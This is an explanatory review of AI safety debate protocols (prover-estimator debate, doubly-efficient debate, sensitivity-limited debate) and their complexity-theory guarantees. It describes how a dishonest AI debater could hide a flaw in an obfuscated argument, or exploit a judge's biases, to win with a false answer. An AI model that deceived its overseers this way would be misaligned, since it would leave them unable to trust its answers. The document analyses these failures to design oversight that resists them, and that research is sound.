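The original case for debate depended on complexity theory, which also shows what debate loses when arguments can be obfuscated. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge who hears no statements can answer only the questions in P. One statement extends this to NP, because the statement can be a certificate. With two statements, one from each debater, Alice has to find a statement that withstands every reply from Bob. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE.

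PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play and how many primes there are with up to 100 digits. The best known prime-counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10^50 steps for the second question. A debate that halves the range each time could settle the number in about 330 rounds, but Bob might have to count the primes himself to know which half to dispute.

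NEXP, which is larger still, contains the questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponentially many steps to check. Ordinary debate can't handle these because the judge can't read a description of everything the argument refers to, so a dishonest debater can keep changing what a short description means. The cross-examination rule from the physics debates solves this in theory by forcing Alice to settle every detail of an exponentially long argument in advance. Barnes and colleagues reported a proof that the rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

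*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read only a small part of a debate. Suppose the answer to a question is the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more to check its output against its two inputs. For questions that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. The paper assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error.

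### What bounded debaters can secure

If the honest debater's computing power is limited, as everyone expected it to be in real AI systems, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's learned concepts would let it handle arguments that would be exponentially long in terms a person could follow, and that debate would let it unpack only the disputed parts. They later concluded that this was too optimistic.

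In the complexity-theory analogy, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE or NEXP to MA (Merlin-Arthur). In MA, Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may use random choices and accept a small chance of error, but otherwise MA resembles NP. Most computer scientists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE. Debate is restricted to MA because a bounded opponent can reliably check only an argument short enough to write out in full. If Alice's argument is that short, Bob can go through every line and point to a false one. If it is longer, he may miss the flaw, so his silence no longer shows that the argument is sound.

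The million-gate circuit is within this limit, since Bob can recompute every gate himself. Debate still spares the judge nearly all of the reading in that case, but the limit means the judge can't trust an argument that nobody has written out. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) similarly proves that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be replaced by a single-prover proof system with the same guarantees, because the checker could run the opponent's program itself.

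### Steps that a model can take and a person cannot

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows more exactly where the loss occurs by separating what people can judge from what the debaters know. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. Brown-Cohen's model has one oracle for human judgement and another for the debater's learned heuristics. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and the heuristics oracle can settle every question that the human judgement oracle can, and more.

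Suppose people could check an answer if someone broke the reasoning down into *T* steps. Alice writes out all *T* steps, Bob names one he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater needs computing time only slightly more than proportional to *T*, and the amount of human judgement doesn't grow with *T*. This is a useful guarantee if *T* is manageable. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, writing out every step for a large piece of software would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

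*T* may be far too large for that. During training, a model may have learned shortcuts that replace an enormous chain of reasoning with a short one that people can't follow. People often reply that any computation a machine performs can be translated into steps small enough for people to follow, with only a polynomial increase in length. Brown-Cohen accepts this but points out that the polynomial could be something like *n*^100.

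Recursion was supposed to avoid writing out the whole translation. Suppose the model's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 human-sized steps to justify. A full account would then have a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she justifies only that one, so they need only 2,000 steps. A third level would reduce a billion steps to 3,000.

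This works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. Alice can fill her list with questions that neither debater's heuristics can answer, and confidently answer "yes" or "no" to each. If exactly one answer is wrong, Bob has to examine all 1,000, which takes the full million steps again. The factoring argument has this form, with one question for each range of possible factors. The problem therefore comes less from an argument's length than from steps that the debaters can't evaluate. When they can answer every question, Bob can go straight to the mistake, and recursion saves as much work as its designers hoped.

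Brown-Cohen considered letting Bob test whether Alice can really answer such questions. In the factoring case, Bob can multiply two large primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she denies a factor that Bob knows is there, he has caught her. A commenter asked why the copy couldn't say "I don't know". Brown-Cohen replied that this answer would count against Alice only if Bob's question was known to be about as hard as the disputed one, and that nobody knew how to state this requirement in a useful form. Bob also can't build such a test for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, because making up an example with a known solution is itself too hard. Later protocols take other approaches. Prover-estimator debate changes what the debaters earn for a flaw that can't be found, and related rules limit how much an argument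 may depend on any single step.

### The same problem without an opponent

Obfuscation doesn't require two debaters. Amplification, which Christiano and others proposed in 2018, trains an AI system on questions too hard for a person to answer directly. A person splits a question into smaller ones, the system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer itself, so it can help with harder questions later. Irving and colleagues observed that debate and amplification match two definitions of the complexity class PSPACE. Debate matches its definition as the questions that games of polynomial length can settle, and amplification matches its definition as the questions that recursion of polynomial depth can settle.

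In reply to a commenter, Barnes described the counterpart of an obfuscated argument in amplification, which is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. If a person asks whether RSA-2048 has a factor in each of many ranges, and the model answers "no" every time, the combined answer is, wrongly, that the number is prime. A person could choose such subquestions without meaning any harm. Irving and colleagues suggested training the question-asking part of the system to expose inconsistent answers, but this works only if that part can tell which answer to question.

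Without expanding the whole tree of subquestions, the person combining the answers can't always tell whether the subquestions were good and produced a right answer or were bad and produced a wrong one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, treats debate as a fast substitute for a much longer procedure. It names obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail as a substitute. Expanding the whole debate would expose the false step, but debate is meant to avoid that computation.

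## Prover-estimator debate, a protocol that makes hidden flaws unprofitable

A debater can hide a flaw in an obfuscated argument only because most of the argument stays unwritten. One defence is to make Alice write out every step before Bob replies. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, drops that requirement and changes the rewards. Instead of winning when Bob fails to find the flaw, Alice has to show that his probability estimates are wrong, and she can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

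### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) worked out what debate can achieve when Alice can write down her whole argument. One of their examples is a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but lawyers can't read every draft the model produces during training. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out *T* steps, and the judge checks only the one Bob disputes. The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits both the honest debater's computation and the judge's work. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

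Both debaters predict what a person would say about each step, so only the judge's check takes human time. After training, the debate runs without people, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The protocol needs an opponent because, although complexity theorists have shown that a weak checker can often verify the work of a single powerful prover, their main theorems fail when the computation consults a black box, such as human judgement.

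People don't always agree, so the main theorem also covers judgements that vary by chance. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She estimates a 75% probability that a person would see such a flaw in one study. A random draw that neither debater can control then leaves the study out with 75% probability. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

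The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. Suppose that shifting the probability of every human judgement by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *K* points. The debate then needs a number of judgements proportional to *K*², which saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. For an argument of a million steps, *K* would have to be well below 1,000. Even with *K* at 1, the judge has to estimate the disputed probability to within about 1/600, and the debate needs roughly 20 million judgements under the published protocol's constants. The number of judgements can therefore be very large even when it doesn't grow with *T*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also produced a computer-checked proof with different constants, and better ones may be possible.

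The main limitation is that there must be a complete argument, in steps people can check, that is short enough to write out. Recursion would shorten the argument, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* showed that it makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### The rules of the 2025 protocol

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover, who answers the question and defends the answer. Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice begins by stating her answer, and Bob gives a probability that it is right. A random draw based on Bob's probability picks one of the possible answers, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches hers. Each round then goes as follows:

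1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The judge compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one his new estimates imply. If the new figure differs in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward proportional to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that much. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses.
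5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the current claim directly, and Alice's reward depends on the gap between that verdict and Bob's estimate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 20%, and Alice says this is too low. She offers three independent pieces of evidence, any two of which would establish the claim. If Bob gives each piece a 60% chance of being correct, his estimates imply about a 65% chance that at least two are correct. This differs from his original 20% by 45 percentage points in the direction Alice predicted, so she earns 0.45 times the stake for that round.

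### One flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither has any idea which. Under the 2020 rules, Bob would have to attack one of them, and nine times in ten he would pick a true one. In prover-estimator debate, he can instead say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true.

Bob's estimates also have to fit his view that the main claim is certainly false. If ten subclaims were independent and each 90% likely, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, and Alice could exploit the gap between that figure and Bob's estimate of zero for the main claim. Bob avoids this by making each estimate depend on the earlier subclaims. The first is 90% likely to be true. If it is, the second has a probability of 8/9, and so on down to the tenth, which must be false if the first nine are true.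 Each subclaim is still 90% likely on its own, but the chance that all ten are true is zero.

Alice now has to choose a subclaim and bet against Bob's 90%. If the subclaim is true, Bob's estimate is too low by 0.1. If it is false, the estimate is too high by 0.9. An Alice who always bets "too low" gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she averages zero. Always betting "too high" also averages zero. With *q* subclaims, Bob's estimate for a true one is off by only 1/*q*.

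If Alice splits the chosen subclaim into ten in the same way, the false step has a 1% chance of being in any particular part. Bob therefore gives each part a 99% probability of being true, and his error on a true part falls to 0.01, or 1/*q*². The larger stakes in later rounds don't help Alice, because raising the stake on a bet that averages zero doesn't change its average.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be confident that the program contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the author probably can't point to one either. Similarly, in the factoring example, Bob can spread his doubt over the ranges of possible factors without finding a factor.

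This calculation assumes that Alice knows no more than Bob. If she knew which subclaim was false, she could pick a true one every time, bet "too low" and collect 0.1 with no risk.

### Estimates that the prover can't beat

Each subclaim is either true or false, so Bob's 90% is never exactly right, but it only has to be good enough that Alice can't profit from the difference. She can't bet against him successfully if, on average over many questions, no simple test that draws on her abilities can tell the true answers to her subclaims from answers drawn at random using Bob's probabilities. Theorists call this outcome indistinguishability. Similarly, gamblers can't beat a weather forecaster who says 30% every day if they can't tell in advance which days will be wet.

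The proof constructs such estimates by repeated correction. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever some test distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, he adjusts them to reduce the difference. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many corrections it needs. The limit depends on the number of subclaims and on how small Alice's advantage has to become, not on how hard the subclaims are to answer.

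Nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because every correction uses the true answers, which might take exponential computation to find. It proves only that, for a given Alice, there is a Bob of limited size whom she can't beat. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces one.

### What honest and dishonest provers earn

The protocol's soundness guarantee says that whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can keep her winnings from the bets close to zero on average. Her only other source of reward is the opening reward, which she then collects about as often as her answer is right. She therefore earns less reward by lying than by telling the truth, provided that an honest Alice can earn the full opening reward.

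The completeness guarantee is that this honest Alice can secure that reward whatever Bob does, provided she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't much change the conclusion. Suppose Bob calls a true claim unlikely. If he then gives honest estimates for the subclaims, they contradict his first estimate and Alice gains. If he keeps lying to stay consistent, his error persists until a person's verdict exposes it in the last round. The stakes grow enough each round that her gain outweighs anything she lost earlier. If they quadruple each round, for example, the first three stakes are 1, 4 and 16, which add up to 21, and the fourth is 64.

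Stability matters because Bob can otherwise split a large lie into small ones across many subclaims. Suppose he gives a true claim a probability of 20% and keeps his later estimates consistent with it. The table shows the probability he must give each subclaim at each level if he treats them as independent and equally likely.

| | Any two of three subclaims suffice | All three subclaims must be true |
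|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 20% | 20% |
| After one split | 29% | 58% |
| After two splits | 35% | 84% |
| After three splits | 40% | 94% |

After three splits, Bob is still wrong by 60 percentage points when any two subclaims suffice, but by only 6 when all three must be true. Alice can still profit if the stakes grow faster than Bob's errors shrink. But faster growth shrinks the opening reward relative to the final stake, and this reward is what makes a correct answer earn more than a wrong one. For long chains of ten-part splits in which every subclaim must be true, the stakes would have to grow about tenfold each round. Each debate would then provide little more training signal than if Bob attacked subclaims at random.

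Together, the guarantees imply that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy after taking into account how Bob will best reply, and Bob then gives that reply. In training, developers would approximate this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

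The guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over a set of questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. Li and colleagues add that Bob's winning reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, which makes training harder. Their October 2026 protocol removes both weaknesses for the same class of stable arguments.

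### The theorem's quantities

Let *n* be the length of the question in bits, and suppose a full argument would take *n*^*c* steps that people can check. Let ε be the size of the errors in Bob's estimates that Alice's argument must withstand, on a scale where the final stake is 1.

- An honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least (1 − ε)/*n* on average.
- An Alice who answers a share *p* of the questions correctly earns at most *p*/*n* + η on average, where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.
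- At equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, if she nearly always has a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims.

For a 1,000-bit question and an ε of 1%, an honest Alice earns at least 0.00099, and one who is right 70% of the time earns at most 0.0007 plus the margin. At equilibrium, Alice is right more than 96% of the time. The difference in reward is small, but simple recursion gives a far weaker training signal. If Bob attacks subclaims at random under simple recursion, training on an *n*-bit question needs about *n*^*c* debates before he exposes a single flaw, which is a billion debates when *n* is 1,000 and *c* is 3. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after a number of debates proportional to *n*.

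Bob's computing cost is less encouraging. Measured in basic operations, each of which may call on Alice's abilities, it is at most proportional to

*q* × 2^(2*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²,

where *q* is the number of subclaims per round and *d* is the number of rounds. The margin η has to be smaller than 1/*n*, or it would swamp the difference in reward, so the bound grows at least as fast as *n*³. It therefore promises a saving only when the full argument would be longer than that.

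The exponential factor comes from the proof, which lists a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of true and false subclaims. The factor *q* × 2^(2*q*) is about 5,000 for five subclaims, 10 million for ten and 22 trillion for twenty. The theorem treats *q* as a constant, but with ε at 10% and a full argument of *n*⁴ steps, its formula gives more than 100 million subclaims per round, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. A trained language model might produce good estimates without listing every combination, but the theorem doesn't show that it would. The theorem is better evidence that the protocol creates the right incentives than that it is computationally practical.

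### Correct arguments that lose

Brown-Cohen and Irving stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If the only argument for a true answer is unstable, an honest Alice can't get a high enough reward with it, but a dishonest Alice doesn't gain either. Developers could notice the problem because her average reward would stay below the level the theorem guarantees for honest play. They would be unable to use some correct answers, but they wouldn't be misled into accepting wrong ones.

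This could rule out many arguments. Barnes pointed out in a comment that the definition requires a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She added that what matters in the end is how quickly a search through the argument reveals the dishonest debater, which depends on both the argument's stability and its size.

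Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims. Irving explained that stability would mean little without this condition, because a known mathematical technique can rewrite almost any problem so that many redundant values support its answer. The rewritten argument would be stable, but Alice might be unable to calculate those values.

Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. One commenter asked what happens when Alice can see the flaw and Bob can't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that it would help if Bob could see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

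Developers can make some arguments stable by voting, a method that John von Neumann used in the 1950s to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. For each human judgement in the original argument, Alice supplies several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority decides. If each piece is right 90% of the time, a majority vote among three pieces is right about 97% of the time, and a vote among eleven is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if three reviews of a drug all rely on the same flawed trial, the majority is no more reliable than a single review.

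The protocol doesn't check whether the pieces of evidence are independent, and asking people about one piece at a time wouldn't reveal it. Someone has to know where the evidence came from, or the debaters have to argue about that too. The missing check also weakens the reassurance about safety, because voting replaces the original question with whether most of the evidence supports the answer. If the evidence shares a common error, the protocol can reward Alice for an answer that is correct for the new question but wrong for the original one.

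A commenter raised a similar worry about the human judge. If people consistently rate pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this. Bob then loses whether he contradicts the judge or gives inconsistent estimates. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. Debate is meant to be a faster way to reach the result of a much larger set of human judgements, which doesn't help if those judgements are biased. He was especially concerned about plans to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

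### How much the protocol changes

Barnes was impressed by the theory but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down recursively. She found the technical paper's title a bit misleading because it mentions avoiding obfuscation, and she believed the authors would change it in the second version. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) still cites the paper under its original title.

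Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch based on debate, asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. He suggested that many people had not realised that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every suspicious argument. She doesn't think the new protocol solves the original examples.

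The physics debates support her view, because small doubts about each step could make even an honest argument look unlikely. Prover-estimator debate would not let a dishonest debater benefit from exploiting this, but it wouldn't guarantee that the honest debater is rewarded. Unlike rejecting suspicious arguments outright, it can accept a long argument without anyone writing it all out, provided the argument is stable, and it gives Alice a reason to look for stable arguments.

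Barnes sees two grounds for hope. One is that obfuscated arguments may rarely cause trouble in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct for most claims or because most things that debaters know have a compact and stable justification. She thinks the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with independent lines of evidence. But she cites Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing paired texts, and may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a compact argument for its meaning. The other hope is a protocol that can identify arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was. People could then trust some large, delicate arguments, such as a proof that a primality test works, while still rejecting the factoring argument.

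Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written that their work offers one route to stability but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving thinks experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation, and he wants more studies with people and datasets that test for it. Barnes would prefer well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and almost always reach the right answer. She argues that studies that look only for a statistically significant improvement need many examples, so each example is cheap and shallow.

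Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show which proof the textbook uses. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence for that.

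### A small trial with language models

Guan and Hou tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Their main experiment used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as the prover and the estimator. They debated multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims in place of people, by majority vote over repeated checks.

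Neither debater clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without steadily declining. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

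Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium don't automatically produce good behaviour under ordinary training. This warning is fair, since the theorem doesn't show how to reach the equilibrium. But their experiment can't establish their further claim that the failure is structural and not a result of scale. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only once every five, or about 20 times. Training the largest version for 120 iterations took four days. The prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much of a strategy for exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, although they mention such strategies in their summary.

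The training also departed from the protocol by scoring the estimator against the judging models' verdicts on its subclaims. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. In the original protocol, the estimator's rewards come from its bets with the prover, and only the last round needs a verdict, because the method is meant for questions whose subclaims nobody can label easily. The AI judges' verdicts were noisy, so even a good estimator would have received unreliable feedback.

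The trial also didn't test obfuscation. Its debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou neither planted hidden flaws nor measured whether the prover produced any. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator separately on coherent subclaims. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws only after joint training works.

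## Limiting how much an argument may depend on a single step

Prover-estimator debate encourages Alice to find robust arguments by letting her bet against Bob's probabilities. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues make robustness an explicit rule. Alice, the proposer, splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob, the critic, can show that too few wrong answers would be enough to overturn her conclusion, she loses at once. Otherwise the debate continues on a subclaim he picks at random, so he never has to know which answer is false.

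### Sampling a literature

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has carried out a quantitative social science project. Readers of the finished paper can't see every decision behind it. The agent might, for example, have run hundreds of comparisons and reported only the most surprising one. Suppose the paper relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice defends the work, and in each of her subclaims she states whether one published paper is correct and supports the assumption.

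Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the assumption. If a majority don't support it, at most 49 do, so Alice has misreported at least 17 of her 66. When Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a misreported paper. He can ignore the other 33, because a mistake there would only strengthen Alice's case.

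If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper reverses the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can avoid this work by objecting that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if she has described every paper correctly.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues apply the same test to rules other than majority voting by using a measure from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all the answers together would reverse the conclusion. In the literature example, any 17 of the 66 cited papers form a sensitive block.

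Fractional block sensitivity measures how thinly errors can be spread while still reversing the conclusion. A saboteur picks a sensitive block at random and reverses it, choosing the probabilities so that each individual answer is changed as rarely as possible. With 66 cited papers, at least one answer must be reversed with probability 17/66 or more. The fractional block sensitivity is the inverse of that figure, 66/17, or about 4. If a conclusion requires all *n* subclaims to be true, the saboteur needs to reverse only one and can choose it uniformly at random, so each answer changes with probability 1/*n* and the fractional block sensitivity is *n*.

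The exact definition is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w(B)* of zero or more. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total

Σ *w(B)*, where for every subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a packing problem: assigning as much weight as possible to the blocks without overloading any single element.

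Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t(i)* of zero or more and looks for the smallest possible total

Σ *t(i)*, where for every sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims in it add up to at least 1.

Bob samples using the weights in the solution, picking each subclaim with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, so if the total is ρ, the subclaim he picks is in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. In the literature example, each of the 66 cited papers has a weight of 1/17 and the other subclaims have a weight of 0, so Bob picks one of the papers uniformly at random.

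The weights are more useful when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a claim about a drug requires one key trial to be sound and at least two of three smaller studies to agree with it, and Alice says all four are fine. The key trial has a weight of 1 and each smaller study a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Bob picks one study to check, choosing the key trial 40% of the time and each smaller study 20% of the time. Whether Alice lied about the key trial or about two of the smaller studies, he finds a lie at least 40% of the time. If he picked evenly among all four, he would find a lie about the key trial only 25% of the time.

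Bob can do this calculation without judging the evidence, because he only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. For an arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims, he might have to consider an enormous number of sensitive blocks. Li and colleagues assume that the debaters agree in advance on a simple rule, and for majority voting the solution follows from symmetry.

### The chance of catching a lie

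Before the debate, the participants fix a limit ρ on the fractional block sensitivity and a depth *d*. In each round, Alice's answers to the subclaims must imply the answer she gave in the round before, or she loses. Bob checks that her argument is within the limit and samples a subclaim, which she then has to support in the same way. After *d* rounds, a person judges the last subclaim directly. If Alice's original answer is false, she loses a single run of the debate with probability at least

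ρ^(−*d*),

whatever strategy she uses.

The proof follows the false answer down the tree. If Alice's answer to the current claim is false but follows from her answers to the subclaims, at least one of those answers is false too. Correcting all the false ones together would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. That block has weight at least 1 and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He then faces the same situation one level down. After *d* rounds, the debate ends on a false answer with probability at least (1/ρ)^*d*, and the person rejects it.

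Suppose every claim in a debate of depth 3 rests on a majority of 99 subclaims, and Alice says each time that two thirds of them are true. The full tree has 99³ leaves, or about 970,000. With a sensitivity of 4, Bob catches a lie in at least one run in 64 on average. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. About 190 runs, each with one human verdict, give a 95% chance of catching a lie.

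The table shows how much this depends on the margin. The last column gives the average number of runs needed to catch a lie when every level of the tree has the same form and Alice hides the lie as well as possible.

| What Alice claims | False answers needed to reverse the conclusion | Fractional block sensitivity | Runs needed at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99, majority needed | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
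| 80 of 99, majority needed | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 66 of 99, majority needed | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 of 99, majority needed | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 of 99, majority needed | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 99 of 99, all needed | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since judges who are willing to run more debates can allow more sensitive arguments.

The guarantee depends on the person's final verdict being correct. If people made random mistakes on 1% of the questions, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. Her argument could survive such mistakes, because 17 of the 66 cited papers would have to be wrong to change the majority, but each run depends on a single verdict. Asking five people each time and taking the majority verdict would reduce the 85% to about 0.2% if their mistakes were independent.

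### Why other protocols can't do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can check the same argument with far fewer human verdicts. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, who sees the whole tree of subclaims and can exchange any messages with Alice. The checker can also ask for human verdicts on the leaves, choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and every leaf asks a different question, a checker that is right with probability 1 − *e*, whether the conclusion is true or false, needs at least

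(1 − 2*e*) × ρ^*d*

verdicts. At a sensitivity of 4, a depth of 3 and an error rate of 5%, that is 58, compared with about 190 for the repeated debate. For three levels of 99-part conjunctions, the minimum is about 873,000.

A checker that can ask only a few questions must leave most of the tree unexamined. High sensitivity means that many different sets of leaves could reverse the conclusion. If the checker asks *m* questions, there is at least one such set for which the probability that it asks about any leaf in the set is at most *m*/ρ^*d*. If the answers in that set are wrong but Alice behaves exactly as she would if they were right, the checker usually receives the same answers as before and reaches the same verdict, which is now wrong.

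The theorem takes Alice's tree as given, so she may be able to find a more robust argument for the same conclusion. It also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) counts only what the judge reads and gives Bob unlimited computing power to find the mistake, so its much smaller figures don't contradict the theorem's. Doubly-efficient debate can also reduce the number of human verdicts to one, but the debaters then have to work through all 970,000 leaves.

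### Learning more from the judge than verdicts

The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the debaters and the judge can learn about it only by asking for verdicts on particular questions. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax it.

If the judge were a program that complexity theorists could inspect, they could translate it into polynomials and test the result at random points. This technique lets a single prover convince a weak checker of anything in PSPACE. Doing the same with a person would require something like reading the code behind human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

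Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study a less demanding case by assuming that a polynomial of low degree describes the judge's answers. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions in her computation and another that encodes the answers. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so a single query at a random point almost always exposes a false set of answers. But the random point usually doesn't correspond to any real question. Mathematicians can extend a database to cover such points, but a person can't answer a query at one. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards handling judges whose answers a simple machine-learning model could learn.

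They also show that some robust arguments can be checked without an opponent. Suppose that reversing 1% of the verdicts in a computation could never change its result. Alice uses cryptography to fix her full list of questions and answers in advance and to prove that they lead to her conclusion. The checker then opens 200 entries at random and compares them with human verdicts. If more than 1% are false, the checker finds one at least 86% of the time. This works only if Alice can't break the cryptography, and she has to carry out the whole computation first, whereas in a recursive debate she has to answer only the subclaims along the path that Bob samples (297 in the three-level example).

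Bob might also use what he knows. The sampling rule doesn't use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and Li and colleagues wonder whether he could exploit the limits of her computing power. One attempt at this was to test Alice on numbers whose factors Bob already knows, but nobody has turned it into a general protocol.

### What improves on the 2025 protocol

The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Bob also follows the same sampling rule whatever Alice does, so he no longer has to adapt to her.

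Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. They expect this to make training more stable, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test it. The term is slightly too strong for Bob in a single run, because if he happens to recognise a false subclaim, he does better to choose it than to sample. After enough repetitions, sampling catches nearly every lie, so he has little to gain from choosing the subclaim himself.

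Alice may also know much more than Bob. In prover-estimator debate, an Alice who knows which subclaim is false can profit by betting on the others. Here, that knowledge doesn't help her avoid Bob's random choice, and the guarantee holds even if she has unlimited computing power. But an honest Alice still has to know the answers to all her subclaims.

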